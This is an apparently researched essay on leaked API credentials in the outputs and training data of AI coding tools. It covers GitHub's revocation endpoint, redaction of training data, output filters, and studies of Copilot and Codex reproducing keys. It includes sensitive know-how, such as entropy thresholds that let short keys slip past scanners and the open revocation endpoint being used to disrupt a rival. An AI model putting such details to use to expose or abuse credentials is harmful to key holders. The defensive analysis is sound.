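An AI developer could make a separate agreement with each issuer. GitLab has done this and still reports to only three outside issuers. The technical demands are light. GitLab asks issuers for a service that limits how many requests it accepts and can safely receive the same report twice. Finding out what each issuer wants may take longer. On a public planning page, *Add automatic response for leaked Postman tokens*, GitLab tells contributors to keep the details of Postman's reporting service in internal notes because partners usually want them private.

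Separate agreements would suit a large AI developer that wanted to start with a few issuers. OpenAI and Anthropic could start with each other, since both already cancel their own keys when GitHub reports them. But the number of agreements would become discouraging as more companies took part. If there were ten AI developers and 300 issuers, for example, they would need 3,000 agreements. Pauley (2022), in *The Need for Standardized Secret Scanning*, raised the same problem with code hosts, and suspected that the work of joining GitHub's programme partly explained why only about 100 issuers had done so by then.

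Sending all reports through GitHub would avoid most of this. Issuers already trust GitHub's signature, so each AI developer would need an agreement only with GitHub, which would check the reports and pass them on.

GitHub has taken a step in this direction with secrets that have not leaked publicly. It introduced a way to report one of its own personal access tokens directly from an alert (*Secret scanning*, 2024). GitHub then treats the token as publicly leaked, revokes it and emails its owner. According to GitHub's documentation from late 2024, anyone who can view a private repository's alerts can click "Report leak" if GitHub has found the token to be active or has not confirmed its status. Because that person may not own the token, GitHub advises them to replace it first and warn the owner if possible, and makes them confirm that they understand the consequence.

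At that stage the button worked only for GitHub's own tokens. On the *Secret scanning* feedback page for the feature, GitHub wrote that it hoped to extend it to other issuers soon, so that customers could start the process "without having to leak the token publicly". It also raised the idea of letting an organisation decide in advance to report certain kinds of private secret automatically. One user replied that it would help to see how and when a token had last been used before deciding to revoke it.

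An extended button would suit context credentials well. Dana's coding tool could warn her that it had copied the Nimbus key into a new file and offer to report it, and Dana would decide whether to accept. The agreement that took effect in March 2026 already includes rules for data from private repositories, so GitHub has at least allowed for the possibility of such reports.

GitHub's agreement with issuers covers only content hosted on GitHub, so it excludes model output. But GitHub can amend the agreement with 30 days' notice, and an issuer that stays in the programme after that accepts the change. GitHub could start reporting keys from model output more easily than any other AI developer, because it runs a coding tool, Copilot, and already has a signing key that hundreds of issuers accept. If it widened the definition of a detected credential, it could report memorised keys from Copilot's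 output without asking any issuer to trust someone new.

Other AI developers might hesitate to use the same channel. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and competes with them, and regular reports would show GitHub which secrets their models reveal and how often. They would also depend on a programme that GitHub can end without notice.

A shared clearing house, run by a body that sells no coding tool, would answer that objection. Each developer and issuer would sign one agreement with it, so the hypothetical ten developers and 300 issuers would need 310 agreements instead of 3,000. However, the clearing house would constantly handle other people's working keys, which would make it a target for thieves. Developers could reduce the danger by encrypting each key so that only its issuer could read it, but the clearing house would then see little beyond the issuer's name and couldn't filter out bad reports.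 Somebody would also have to pay for it and persuade hundreds of issuers to join, when most of them already get free reports from GitHub.

Pauley proposed putting the destination inside the credential. A key would take the form `credential://[key]@example.com`, and the issuer would publish a record under its internet domain name showing where to send reports. Any finder could then work out whom to notify without a register of patterns. A mistyped domain could send a live key to whoever owned the misspelt address, so Pauley also proposed a checksum over the whole string to prevent this. The checksum would be essential with AI models, because a model can get one character of a domain wrong as easily as a programmer can. The scheme would not help with keys already in training data, which have the old formats, and issuers would have to accept reports from finders they had never dealt with.

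For the next few years, GitHub looks like the best place to start. It could begin with Copilot's output and later accept reports from other AI developers willing to send them. A clearing house makes sense only once several AI developers want to report, and so far none has publicly offered to.

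## The case for letting any finder revoke a credential directly

An AI developer can get a leaked GitHub token cancelled without an agreement with anyone. In April 2025 GitHub made a revocation endpoint generally available. Anyone can send this web address a personal access token they have found, "even if it's not yours", and GitHub will revoke it. In March 2026 GitHub extended the endpoint to OAuth tokens, which let other apps act for a user, and to two types of token that belong to GitHub Apps, the add-ons that users connect to their accounts.

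The finder sends only the credentials:

```json
{
  "credentials": [
    "ghp_(the rest of the token)"
  ]
}
```

According to GitHub's technical documentation, *Revocation*, the endpoint is for credentials that the caller does not own and may have found on GitHub or elsewhere. GitHub rejects any request that comes with a login. If a submitted token is live, GitHub revokes it, cuts off its access to any organisation at once, records the event in the holder's security log and emails the holder. GitHub cannot reverse the revocation, so the holder has to create a new token.

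A caller may make 60 requests an hour, with up to 1,000 credentials in each:

60 × 1,000 = 60,000 credentials an hour

At that rate, a single caller could submit 1.44 million credentials a day. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 349 live GitHub tokens in public datasets, which would fit in one request. Even if GitHub had issued all 543,699 live credentials that Truffle Security found in public code, one caller could submit them in about nine hours.

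GitHub describes the limit as a measure against abuse, but guessing tokens would be hopeless even without it. If a billion live tokens existed, each with thirty random characters, someone making 60,000 guesses an hour would wait about 10³⁶ years for the first hit. The limit also does little to restrain someone who already has many real tokens.

### What an AI developer could do with it now

Suppose Dana once pasted a GitHub token into a tutorial on a personal website, which GitHub's scanner doesn't check. A script still uses the token to update Dana's forecast site every night. An AI developer trained its model on the tutorial, and now Omar's coding tool prints the token.

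The developer can recognise the prefix `ghp_`, check the checksum, confirm that the token was not in anything the tool read during Omar's session, and submit the token. It doesn't need a contract, a signing key or the public address that PyPI requires from its reporters. It also doesn't have to disclose that it trained on Dana's tutorial, so it has one less reason not to report the token.

Submitting an invented token does almost no harm, because GitHub has no matching token to revoke. The endpoint is therefore useful to a company that builds its tool on another company's model and has no training data to search. It could submit every well-formed GitHub token that its tool produced but had not copied from the session, without working out whether the model had memorised the token or made it up.

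Mistakes about context credentials are much worse. If the developer overlooks that the token came from the user's own settings file, it will permanently cancel a customer's working token in the middle of a job. An issuer that receives a partner report can still decide to email the holder first, but the endpoint leaves the decision to the finder. The developer should therefore submit nothing when its record of the session is incomplete.

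The developer also wouldn't learn how many of the tokens were live. GitHub documents only the reply "Accepted" for a successful request, and PyPI similarly doesn't tell its reporters the outcomes.

GitHub's list of five accepted types also omits the `ghs_` tokens that GitHub gives to installed apps, though these expire within an hour. Its omission of the private keys that apps use to obtain those tokens is more serious. Risky Bulletin's *Inside CISA's disastrous secrets leak* (2026) covers credentials that the US government's cybersecurity agency exposed. Days after the journalist Brian Krebs reported the leak, a GitHub app key with full rights over the agency's GitHub organisation still worked. If this was an app's private key, as the description suggests, the endpoint would not have accepted it.

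### Whether having the key is permission enough

Strangers could abuse an open endpoint, but GitHub acts only on the complete token, and anyone who has the complete token could usually do something worse with it. A malicious stranger with Dana's token might copy private code or put a backdoor in a program that other people install. Revoking the token would only interrupt one script and end the stranger's own access.

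Two other projects also treat possession of a secret as grounds for revocation. Ory's *Revoke API Key (self-service)* describes how Talos, its key-management product, revokes a key for any caller who presents the full secret. Ory requires an administrator's token for its other management commands but not for this one. Ory intends the command for the key's rightful holder, but the software cannot distinguish that person from a finder. CBonnell's *PoCK* proposes a standard way to show that someone other than the owner has the private key for a website's encryption certificate, so that the certificate's issuer must revoke it.

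The argument is good, but it compares only what a stranger could do, and people also care about what they can get away with. Suppose a competitor of Dana's finds a token that can only read public files. Using it would gain the competitor nothing, but revoking it on the morning of a product launch might do real damage, and GitHub invites people to revoke tokens they find. The competitor could face a criminal charge for logging in with the token, but probably wouldn't face even a complaint for revoking it anonymously. Such cases are probably rare, since a token with so little access seldom supports anything important, but they are the reason for the word "usually".

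The argument also doesn't account for honest mistakes. An AI developer was never going to steal Dana's code, so if its software wrongly submits a thousand tokens, the fair comparison is with leaving them alone. Compared with that, the mistake breaks a thousand programs with no benefit to offset them.

### What the holder loses

Dana may first learn of the revocation when the forecast site stops updating. Proof, an online notarisation company in GitHub's partner programme, tells customers with a leaked key to create a replacement before revoking the leaked one. A finder cannot do this, because only the holder can create the replacement. An outdated weather page does little harm, but the same type of token might be part of the system that delivers a hospital's software updates, and the finder cannot tell what a token is used for without logging in as the holder.

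The obvious alternative is to warn the holder and wait, which GitGuardian has tried on a fairly large scale. Sugue (2026), in *GitGuardian launches programme to warn on leaked credentials*, reports that since the spring GitGuardian had linked 3,913 high-impact credentials to 1,532 companies and contacted all of them, usually reaching at least five people at each. Only 35% of the companies responded. Some of the others may have replaced their keys without replying, so the figure probably understates how many acted. Still, GitGuardian had managed to identify and reach these companies. An AI developer with only a token from a model's output would often not know whom to write to, while GitHub has the holder's email address.

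For a token that strangers can already read, sudden revocation is usually the lesser harm.

Revoking a token also doesn't show whether a thief has already used it. GitHub tells the token's owner that somebody disclosed it through the revocation endpoint, but never asks the finder where the token was or how long it had been there. Dana can search the account's logs, but won't know whether to start with last week or three years ago. For AWS keys, Elastic's *AWS IAM CompromisedKeyQuarantine Policy Attached to User* advises security staff to follow Amazon's instructions before deleting a compromised key, and to search for suspicious activity both before and after Amazon restricted it. Revoking a token doesn't erase the logs, but Dana may create a new token, get the site running again and look no further. An optional field for where and when the finder discovered the token would help, and finders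 could still leave out their names.

Anonymity protects a researcher who fears a lawsuit from an embarrassed company. It also lets an AI developer whose tools have printed thousands of tokens cancel them without outsiders learning of the problem. The developer could publish totals, but token holders couldn't check them because their notices don't identify the finder.

### Restricting the key, or waiting a day

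Amazon Web Services (AWS) responds to exposed keys more gently, with what it calls quarantine. It attaches a policy that forbids certain actions but leaves the key working, to avoid what AWS describes as disruption to customers' production systems. It then opens a support case and notifies the holder by email and on the account's dashboard.

An open endpoint could likewise restrict a key as soon as a stranger reports it and let the holder decide when to cancel it. But the issuer must guess which actions a thief would want. Convective's *5 Things AWS Key Quarantine Won't Do When Your Key Leaks* describes Amazon's policy as a list of blocked, expensive actions, which leaves a thief free to do anything not on the list. Holders may also never cancel the key. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that 88% of the leaked keys Truffle Security tested were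 still active, and that 768 gave full control of corporate accounts.

The other compromise is to warn the holder and revoke the key after a fixed delay. Whether this makes sense depends largely on how long the key has been public. Suppose that a sudden outage would cost Dana $2,000, that a theft would cost $50,000, and that Dana has a 35% chance of replacing the key within a day of a warning. (All three numbers are invented, though the last borrows GitGuardian's response rate.) A day's delay saves, on average,

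0.35 × $2,000 = $700

and costs $50,000 multiplied by the chance that a theft begins that day. The two are equal when that chance is 1.4%.

Truffle Security found that the median live credential in its scan of public code had been exposed for 784 days. If nobody has misused a key in that time, the chance that someone will start the next day is perhaps one in 785, or 0.13%, and waiting is worthwhile. For a key exposed this morning, the chance is probably far above 1.4%. In one case in Truffle Security's *The Dig*, an AI agent went from a key on public GitHub to a store of further secrets in five minutes. Even very short delays can matter. Aikido, a security company, cites a finding that deleted Amazon keys kept working for about four seconds, long enough to create new credentials.

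Memorised credentials mostly come from old public files, so a day's notice before revocation makes more sense for them than for fresh leaks. But a finder rarely knows whether a thief is already using a key, and a key from private training data may never have been exposed before. Quarantining the key and revoking it a day later would handle both uncertainties better than either measure alone.

### Beyond GitHub

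GitHub's endpoint is useless for Dana's Nimbus key, and no other large issuer appears to run an equivalent that invites reports from strangers. According to Ayrey, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, automatically revokes its own tokens when an organisation on its Enterprise plan pushes one to a public repository. But that depends on Hugging Face finding the token itself.

Existing standards don't let just anyone who finds a credential revoke it. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, from the internet standards body IETF, the request comes from the client, the application that uses the token. The IETF draft *Global Token Revocation* (2026) would let one system ask another to revoke all of a user's tokens. It sensibly requires the caller to authenticate, because the caller needs only something like the user's email address, not the tokens themselves.

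*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an Open Revocable Key Standard, which aims for every leaked credential to be dead or dying within sixty seconds of discovery. According to OffSeq's summary of the draft, also titled *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (2026), each key would identify its issuer so that software could look up the issuer's revocation endpoint. Anyone with the key could then revoke it without logging in. Issuers could quarantine the key first and notify the holder, to limit the harm from malicious requests.

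This resembles Pauley's idea of putting the destination inside the credential, but it also specifies what happens when the report arrives. Neither would help much with old keys. Because a finder has to send the whole key, an attacker could use a false revocation address to collect working keys. AI developers would need to check each address against a trusted list of issuers.

Ayrey, chief executive of Truffle Security, makes a simpler request of issuers: "Offer bulk revocation." Emailing holders one by one is unrealistic at the scale of the company's scans. Truffle Security has since started a Secrets Revocation Program, and Truffle Security's *Events* advertises a talk on how issuers can join. An issuer that already cancels keys when GitHub reports them has most of the necessary software. To let anyone revoke a key, the issuer would have to accept requests without GitHub's signature, limit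 the number of requests, and be willing to explain to a customer why a stranger could cancel their key.

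## The case for cleaning the training data instead of watching the outputs

An AI developer could look for Dana's key before Omar sees it. The developer already has every file it plans to train on, so it can search them all, remove the keys and train a model that has none to repeat. There is a good case for doing this instead of reporting keys to issuers, although nobody appears to have argued outright that developers should. The position is inferred from the practice of several makers of open coding models, who remove credentials without mentioning any report.

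Watching the output finds keys slowly. Suppose a model would print one particular key in one response out of every ten million (an invented rate). The chance that the key turns up at least once in a million responses is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

or a little under 10%. The model may never print most of the keys in its corpus, but strangers can still copy those keys from the public files that the developer collected. One search of the corpus finds every key that the scanner can recognise, however rarely the model would print it.

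A match in the training data can also be traced to the file it came from. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, a collection of code from 224 million GitHub repositories, records the repository, commit and path of every file, and lists the repositories that contain an identical copy. A developer could use these records to reconstruct the public URL that PyPI requires with each report.

The developer also doesn't have to work out whether a key came from a user's own files, because anyone can already read every key in a corpus of public files. Invented credentials are less of a problem too, though some must be entering the corpus as people publish code that AI tools wrote.

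### Two searches for live keys in training data

Truffle Security, which sells secret scanning, has shown that searching training data for credentials is practical on a large scale. It copied the public datasets on Hugging Face, about 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files, converted archives and other special formats into plain text, and ran its own scanner, TruffleHog. Ayrey reports 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 datasets. Those datasets are fewer than 1% of the roughly 815,000 the company tried to scan, but they include some of the best-known collections that AI developers use to train open models. The scan finished without errors on only about 670,000 datasets, so the true total is probably higher.

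TruffleHog tested each candidate credential by presenting it to the service it belonged to, and counted it as live only if the service accepted it. For some credentials, the company also requested figures such as the size of a database or storage bucket. According to Ayrey, it did not read database rows, list or download stored files, or change anything, and it used the 11,496 live keys to AI services only to check that they worked. An AI developer could skip the test, since it has to remove a key from the training data whether the key is live or dead.

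The keys varied widely in importance. They included 8,557 keys to Google Cloud projects and 8,594 database logins. Many of the databases had names like "test" or "todo", and the median database cluster running MongoDB, a popular database program, held only 2.8 megabytes, but the largest held 617.7 gigabytes. Database logins also usually have no issuer to report them to.

Truffle Security has an obvious interest in reporting large numbers, and it timed a later study, *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, to the launch of a product for analysing such keys. Still, a count of keys that worked is much stronger evidence than the usual count of strings that look like keys, and the datasets are public, so a sceptic could repeat the search. Ayrey writes that using one top-tier AI key up to its monthly spending limit would cost more than the whole scan did. The highest limit Ayrey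 mentions is $200,000, which is very little for a company that trains large models.

The company had already tried this on a smaller scale. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a search of the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many AI developers train on. The search used 20 servers to scan 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages and found 11,908 live credentials, again counting only those that a service accepted. Nearly 1,500 were keys to Mailchimp, an email marketing service, which developers had put directly into their web pages' code.

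Leon's title overstates what the search could show, because Leon examined Common Crawl rather than DeepSeek's own files. DeepSeek may have removed some of the keys before training.

### How one key reaches a thousand datasets

Of the live keys on Hugging Face, 44% were in more than one dataset, and 19,380 were in ten or more. People often build a dataset by filtering somebody else's or combining it with others, then publish the result with the keys still in it. Of the keys in ten or more datasets, 99.3% had passed through one of a few large collections of scraped code and web pages. The Stack and its copies alone contained 51,571 different live keys. Two people had uploaded nearly the same educational subset of The Stack, and all 19,977 live keys in one upload were also in the other.

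The most widely copied key gave access to Infura, a service for blockchain developers. Somebody pasted it once into a ChatGPT conversation. WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, included that conversation, and other people copied it until the key was in 10,162 places across 1,131 datasets.

Chatbot conversations are a fairly new way for secrets to enter training data. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of public chatbot conversations about code, found 84 in which the user had supplied a real secret. A different set of chat logs contained a working Amazon key belonging to a Brazilian lending company, and people copied that set about 18 times. AI developers have far more conversations than these public collections contain.

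Common Crawl also contains repeated keys. Leon found 63% of the live keys on more than one page, and one key to Walk Score, which rates how walkable neighbourhoods are, appeared 57,029 times.

Because repetition is the main cause of exact memorisation, these figures are a rough guide to which keys a model is most likely to repeat. But copies in separate datasets matter only if a developer trains on several of those datasets and doesn't remove the duplicates. The most widely copied keys also may not be the most dangerous. Any visitor to those 57,029 pages could read the Walk Score key, and a stranger could probably do little with it except look up walking scores.

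### Removing keys before training

Redaction means replacing a sensitive string with a placeholder, so that the line `key = "nimbus_k4Tq9ZrB3vYp7hW2bXdM"` becomes `key = "<KEY>"`. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, describes the usual procedure. People mark the sensitive strings in a sample of files, and the developer trains a detector on that sample and then runs it on the whole corpus.

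Credentials are much easier to remove before training than after. The Turing Way's case study of BigCode, the open project that made the StarCoder coding models, explains that removing particular information from a trained model's weights was still an unsolved problem. BigCode therefore redacted its data before training. A developer that starts cleaning its training data today protects its next model, but its current one may still repeat Dana's key.

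*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, is blunter and rejects any sample that contains a credential. It looks for known formats, and it also measures how random a string is by its Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the string's characters that are character *i*. The twenty random characters in Dana's key are all different, so each pᵢ is 1/20 and the entropy is log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits per character. The variable name `weather_forecast_url` also has twenty characters, but some are repeated, so it scores only 3.55. A threshold of 4 would separate the two. A threshold of 4.5 would miss every string of twenty characters, because none can score above 4.32. Short keys with no recognisable prefix can therefore get past this type of scanner even when they are perfectly random.

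A lower threshold would catch more credentials, along with many harmless strings. In *WildCode Revisited*, a search for strings shaped like keys flagged 1,380 conversations. Further filtering left 209, and manual inspection confirmed real secrets in 111, about 8% of those first flagged. An AI developer that only removes strings can accept this rate, because removing a sample key from the training data does almost no harm to the model. If the developer reported the same strings, issuers would have to look up many that they never issued.

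Even people who search files for keys miss some. BigCode published a set of files for training detectors, with 308 keys labelled. The description on Hugging Face gives the labels for keys a precision of 91% and a recall of 78%, which means that about 9% of the strings labelled as keys were something else and the labels missed about 22% of the real keys. A detector trained on these labels may well inherit some of these mistakes.

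Repetition makes a recall of 78% worse than it sounds. Suppose Dana's key occurs in ten files and a detector has a 78% chance of noticing each copy, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 92%

The developer can greatly improve these odds by deleting every exact copy of each key that the detector finds. Dana's key then stays in the data only if the detector misses all ten copies. If the misses were independent, the probability of that would be 0.22¹⁰, or about one in 3.8 million. In practice the odds would be far less favourable, because a detector that doesn't recognise Nimbus's format will probably miss every copy.

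Removing near-duplicates helps with the keys that a detector misses. For the training version of The Stack v3, Hugging Face broke each file into overlapping runs of five tokens. For two files with sets of runs *A* and *B*, it calculated the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity score is the number of runs two files share, divided by the number of different runs across both. Hugging Face grouped files that scored at least 0.7 and kept one from each group. A forked copy of a long `forecast.py` with one altered line would be grouped with the original. But a tutorial that quotes only a few lines of Dana's program, including the key, would be too different to join the group.

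Language models can do the redaction too, and probably do it better than older detectors. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) had a Google model rewrite more than 20,000 artificial sentences containing 108 kinds of personal detail. The model removed 99% of the details, while a commercial detector found 53%. The model was also less likely to change harmless numbers. Most of the details were official numbers rather than API keys, so the result may not carry over fully to credentials. Rewriting also takes a lot of computation, in the worst case about a third of what is needed to train on the same data, though using smaller models can reduce this.

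The method has the model write a replacement that fits the context instead of leaving a blank. For keys, an obvious placeholder would be better. If the model replaced Dana's key with a realistic fake, the next model might learn to invent more convincing keys, and issuers would get more reports of fake keys.

Jiang and colleagues hope that refinement will let AI developers train on the enormous amount of text that isn't on the public web. The case for cleaning is strongest for this private text. If a key appears only in a user's private session, deleting it from the training data may be enough to protect it, but if the cleaning misses the key, the model could expose it to a stranger for the first time.

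Redacting keys from the training data doesn't stop a model from learning to write keys into code. Leon argues that dead keys and sample keys teach this just as live ones do. The same is surely true of a placeholder like `<KEY>`, since the model still learns that something belongs between the quotation marks. A tool that has learned this can then insert a real key from Dana's `.env` file, however clean its training data was.

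### Checking what the tool writes

A developer that cleans its training data therefore still needs a filter on its tool's output, to catch context credentials and any key that the cleaning missed. The simplest filter withholds any string that matches an issuer's pattern. A developer that has searched its corpus can add a more precise test by storing a hash of every key it removed and comparing new output with the list. This test would be especially useful for models that the developer trained before it began cleaning.

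Over the past year, GitHub has built something close to an output filter into its coding tools. In March it extended secret scanning to AI coding agents (*GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March*, 2026). In October it announced a small AI model that reads the code around a string to judge whether it is a secret, which lets the model find ordinary passwords (Havens, *Secret protection must scale with software*, 2026). The model can judge a batch of candidates in under two milliseconds (Pogorelec, *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*, 2026). A check that fast would hardly delay a coding tool's answer.

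By GitHub's figures, push protection was then stopping about 30% of newly detected secrets before they entered a project's history. GitHub found the rest after they had been exposed. It thinks the new model could more than double the number that push protection stops.

Copilot users can access the model through the `/security-review` command, which examines recent changes before anyone uploads them. GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) says that the checks for secrets are off by default and cost extra credits. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ пишет код, ИИ за собой подтирает*, reports that the checks entered public preview on 17 November, that both people and coding agents can run them, and that companies can build them into their own agents. On the same day, GitHub added secret detection to Copilot's automatic code reviews, which look only at a project's current changes,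 not its whole history.

These checks work well for Dana's own key. Copilot warns Dana that the new program contains the key, and Dana moves it back to the settings file. The key never becomes public, so nobody has to revoke it.

The checks work much less well for a memorised credential. Suppose Copilot has memorised Dana's key and writes it into Omar's program, and Omar has switched the checks on. Omar sees the warning and deletes a key he doesn't recognise, and Dana never hears about it. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) says the reviews recognise more than 500 types of secret, in formats that GitHub worked out with over 150 companies in its partner programme. But it mentions only comments to the person making the change, not reports to those companies.

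By catching the key before Omar uploads the program, the check also prevents a report that might have got the key revoked. If he had uploaded the program to a public repository and nothing had blocked the upload, GitHub's ordinary scanner would have found the key and reported it to Nimbus. GitHub could correct this by sending Nimbus any key that Copilot wrote and that wasn't in Omar's files, but that is what the first proposal asks for.

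### The key still works for everyone else

Redaction has the same weakness, because it changes the developer's copy of `forecast.py` but leaves Dana's original on GitHub, where anyone can still take the key. The developer must also find the key before removing it, and by then it has nearly all the information it needs to report the key.

Hugging Face's releases illustrate the gap. It redacted the version of The Stack v3 intended for training, but also published the full collection with the original file contents. It warns that these may include credentials and API keys, and makes users responsible for redacting whatever they take. The collection's page doesn't mention telling issuers. Truffle Security found its 543,699 live keys in this full collection. The same happened with StarCoder 2 in 2024. One of its makers said on Hugging Face that the team had removed API keys from the training copy,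 but the original files in a public software archive still contained them.

There are decent reasons to publish the raw files, since they were already public and some researchers want to do their own filtering. Leon makes a similar defence of Common Crawl, whose purpose is to give people a faithful copy of the web. Developers can ask Hugging Face to remove their code from The Stack, but *Fresh Data for Coding Models* notes that the removal takes effect only in later releases, so anyone who downloaded an earlier release still has the code and any key it contained.

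Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* explains that the company runs TruffleHog on every upload and emails the user if the scanner confirms that a secret works. Truffle Security's *TruffleHog partners with Hugging Face to scan for secrets* adds that the scanner checks each new or modified file. A network fault can make a live key fail the test, and users can turn the emails off, so the absence of an email is weak evidence that an upload contains no live keys.

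But the email often goes to someone who can't cancel the key. If a researcher uploads a collection of scraped code that includes `forecast.py`, Hugging Face emails the researcher, who has never heard of Dana. The researcher can delete the file, but only Dana or Nimbus can cancel the key. According to Ayrey, every live Amazon, Google Cloud, Azure, Docker and database credential that Truffle Security could trace belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher.

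Hugging Face automatically revokes its own tokens only for Enterprise customers. Truffle Security found 787 that were still live, and 237 of them could change models or datasets. About 700 were in data that someone else had scraped, and in 63 cases the owners had uploaded their own tokens. As the issuer, Hugging Face could presumably revoke these too. It may be reluctant to break the work of users who haven't asked for the service, but a stranger could use a token with write access to replace a popular model with a malicious one.

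Truffle Security's handling of the keys it found in Common Crawl is the best evidence for what an AI developer could do with a list of keys from its corpus. The company considered writing to about 12,000 website owners, but many would not have known what an API key was, and it worried that spam filters would catch the messages. It instead contacted the issuers with the most affected customers. Leon reports that those issuers together revoked or replaced several thousand keys. This is the company's own account and gives no exact figure, but several thousand out of 11,908 is a good result for a finder that neither hosted the pages nor issued the keys.

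Before publishing the Hugging Face findings, it notified the holders and issuers of the most dangerous credentials, including one that gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data. For the rest, it contacted the issuers whose customers were worst affected so that they could revoke keys in bulk, and used its existing reporting channels with partners. Ayrey doesn't say how many keys were revoked as a result.

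An AI developer that redacts its corpus could do the same with little extra work. It could sort the keys by issuer, add the public address of the file each key came from, and send the lists to the issuers before deleting anything. This should also get keys revoked sooner than waiting for their holders to act. According to GitHub figures reported by Pogorelec, manual revocation takes around 40 days on average, and more than 90 days for roughly one exposed secret in five.

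It is hard to tell from outside whether any of the largest AI developers already removes keys from its training data and tells their issuers. These developers keep their training data private, so nobody else can search it as Truffle Security searched Hugging Face, and none appears to have announced that it tells issuers about the keys it removes. Cleaning the data is still worth doing because it protects Omar from a stranger's key and the developer from embarrassment, but it protects Dana only if somebody also tells Nimbus.

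## Whether coding tools emit credentials that still work

An AI developer has little reason to report keys from its tools' output unless some of those keys still work. Coding tools have reproduced real keys from their training data, but the only two keys clearly identified as working in a published test were samples from the public documentation of Stripe, a payment company.

Most of the evidence comes from three studies of models that are now very old, and several later accounts exaggerate the best-known result.

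### The 2,702 strings from Copilot

*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* describes a test of GitHub's Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer in the summer of 2023. The researchers chose 18 types of credential that GitHub scans for and wrote a pattern for each. They used GitHub's code search to collect public files containing each type, removed false matches and picked 50 files per type at random, 900 in total. They deleted the key from each file, along with any other keys they recognised, and asked the tool to fill the gap. If they had picked Dana's `forecast.py`, the tool would have received the whole program except the key, and Omar would rarely give a tool that much help by accident.

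Copilot offered up to ten suggestions for each file and made 8,127 altogether. The researchers discarded any string that didn't match the pattern for its type of credential. They then removed strings with unusually low entropy, obvious sequences such as "AAAA", and English words such as "EXAMPLE". That left 2,702 strings, which the researchers called "plausible", meaning only that they looked right. Copilot must have invented many of them. Of its suggestions for GitHub personal access tokens, 27% passed, but the researchers didn't verify the checksum that GitHub builds into those tokens. Doing so would have exposed nearly all the invented ones.

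The researchers searched GitHub for each of the 2,702 strings to find memorised keys, and found 200 (7.4%). Copilot had restored the same key they had deleted in 103 cases and supplied a key from another file in the other 97. The researchers later repeated the test on four more models.

| Tool or model | Suggestions | Passed the filters | Found on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 | 200 |
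| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 | 18 |
| Code Llama | 194 | 100 | 24 |
| Stable Code | 70 | 52 | 11 |
| Gemini | 551 | 445 | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 353 | 96 | 4 |

Gemini's high pass rate means little, because the researchers told the two chatbots how each key should begin and how long it should be.

A key on GitHub may have stopped working years ago. The researchers tried only three types of key, all test keys that payment companies issue so that programmers can practise without moving real money. They did not try the other fifteen types because using strangers' keys might have done harm. Judging by the pass rates, perhaps 800 of Copilot's 2,702 strings belonged to the three types they tried.

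The two keys that worked were Stripe test keys, which the researchers traced to examples in Stripe's documentation. Five of the six models produced one of them and four produced the other, probably because programmers copy these examples into many tutorials. The researchers saw no need to notify anyone.

The study never established that the 200 keys worked, though the website Audience Intelligence describes them as "real, working secrets". GitGuardian notes that the researchers did not confirm whether the keys were active, but the same article says the models can suggest "valid and operational secrets". Jha and colleagues write that commercial tools exposed thousands of credentials from their training code, "including at least two that remained valid". Two keys did work, but Stripe had published them on purpose, and the "thousands" must include every invented string that passed the filters.

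Some of the rest of the 200 may have worked, since the untested types included keys to AWS, Google and GitHub. In the survey of leaked configuration files described earlier, about 9% of the secrets were valid. At that rate, about 18 of Copilot's 200 would have been valid. This is only a guess, because the two groups of keys may differ a lot in age and type.

The researchers also wrote 90 shorter prompts by hand. Eight of Copilot's 781 suggestions in reply (1%) were keys that the researchers found on GitHub, compared with 2.5% for the prompts built from real files. CodeWhisperer, Stable Code, Gemini and ChatGPT produced none. Unlike most requests to a coding tool, even these short prompts led up to a place where a key belonged. The paper also cites an internal trial from 2021, in which Ziegler found that Copilot rarely recited its training data.

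Copilot already had an optional filter that hid suggestions resembling public code. Turning it on cut the number of strings that passed the researchers' checks from 2,702 to 1,396, and the share of those found on GitHub from 7% to about 5%. Those percentages imply that the number of memorised keys fell from 200 to roughly 70, though the paper describes the fall as small. CodeWhisperer's version of the filter made almost no difference.

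### Tests of Codex and of open models

Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023), in *CodexLeaks*, looked for personal information in the output of Codex, the OpenAI model that Copilot was based on. They collected five responses to each of 512 prompts and used a statistical filter to remove responses that the model had probably not memorised. They then kept those with between 1 and 100 matches on GitHub, since private information seldom appears in more places than that, and read the remaining 124 themselves. They confirmed 43 leaks, which they describe as about 8% of the prompts and which amount to 1.7% of the 2,560 responses.

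Most of the leaks were dates of birth, email addresses and phone numbers. The 125 prompts that asked for secrets produced only four leaks: two passwords or similar strings, a private key and an item of biometric data. The researchers did not try to log in to any account. One password they print has the format of a bcrypt hash, so a thief couldn't simply type it in to log in. Services store these scrambled versions to check passwords without keeping the passwords themselves.

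Niu and colleagues suggest that secrets were rarer than personal details because of GitHub's secret scanning. This may be part of the reason, since people who receive an alert may delete the key before anyone trains on the file. But they did not test this, and a scanner that looks for fixed formats misses ordinary passwords. The researchers also reported their findings to GitHub and OpenAI. GitHub pointed to its procedure for removing content from its platform but didn't respond to the concern about the model, and OpenAI had not replied when the paper came out.

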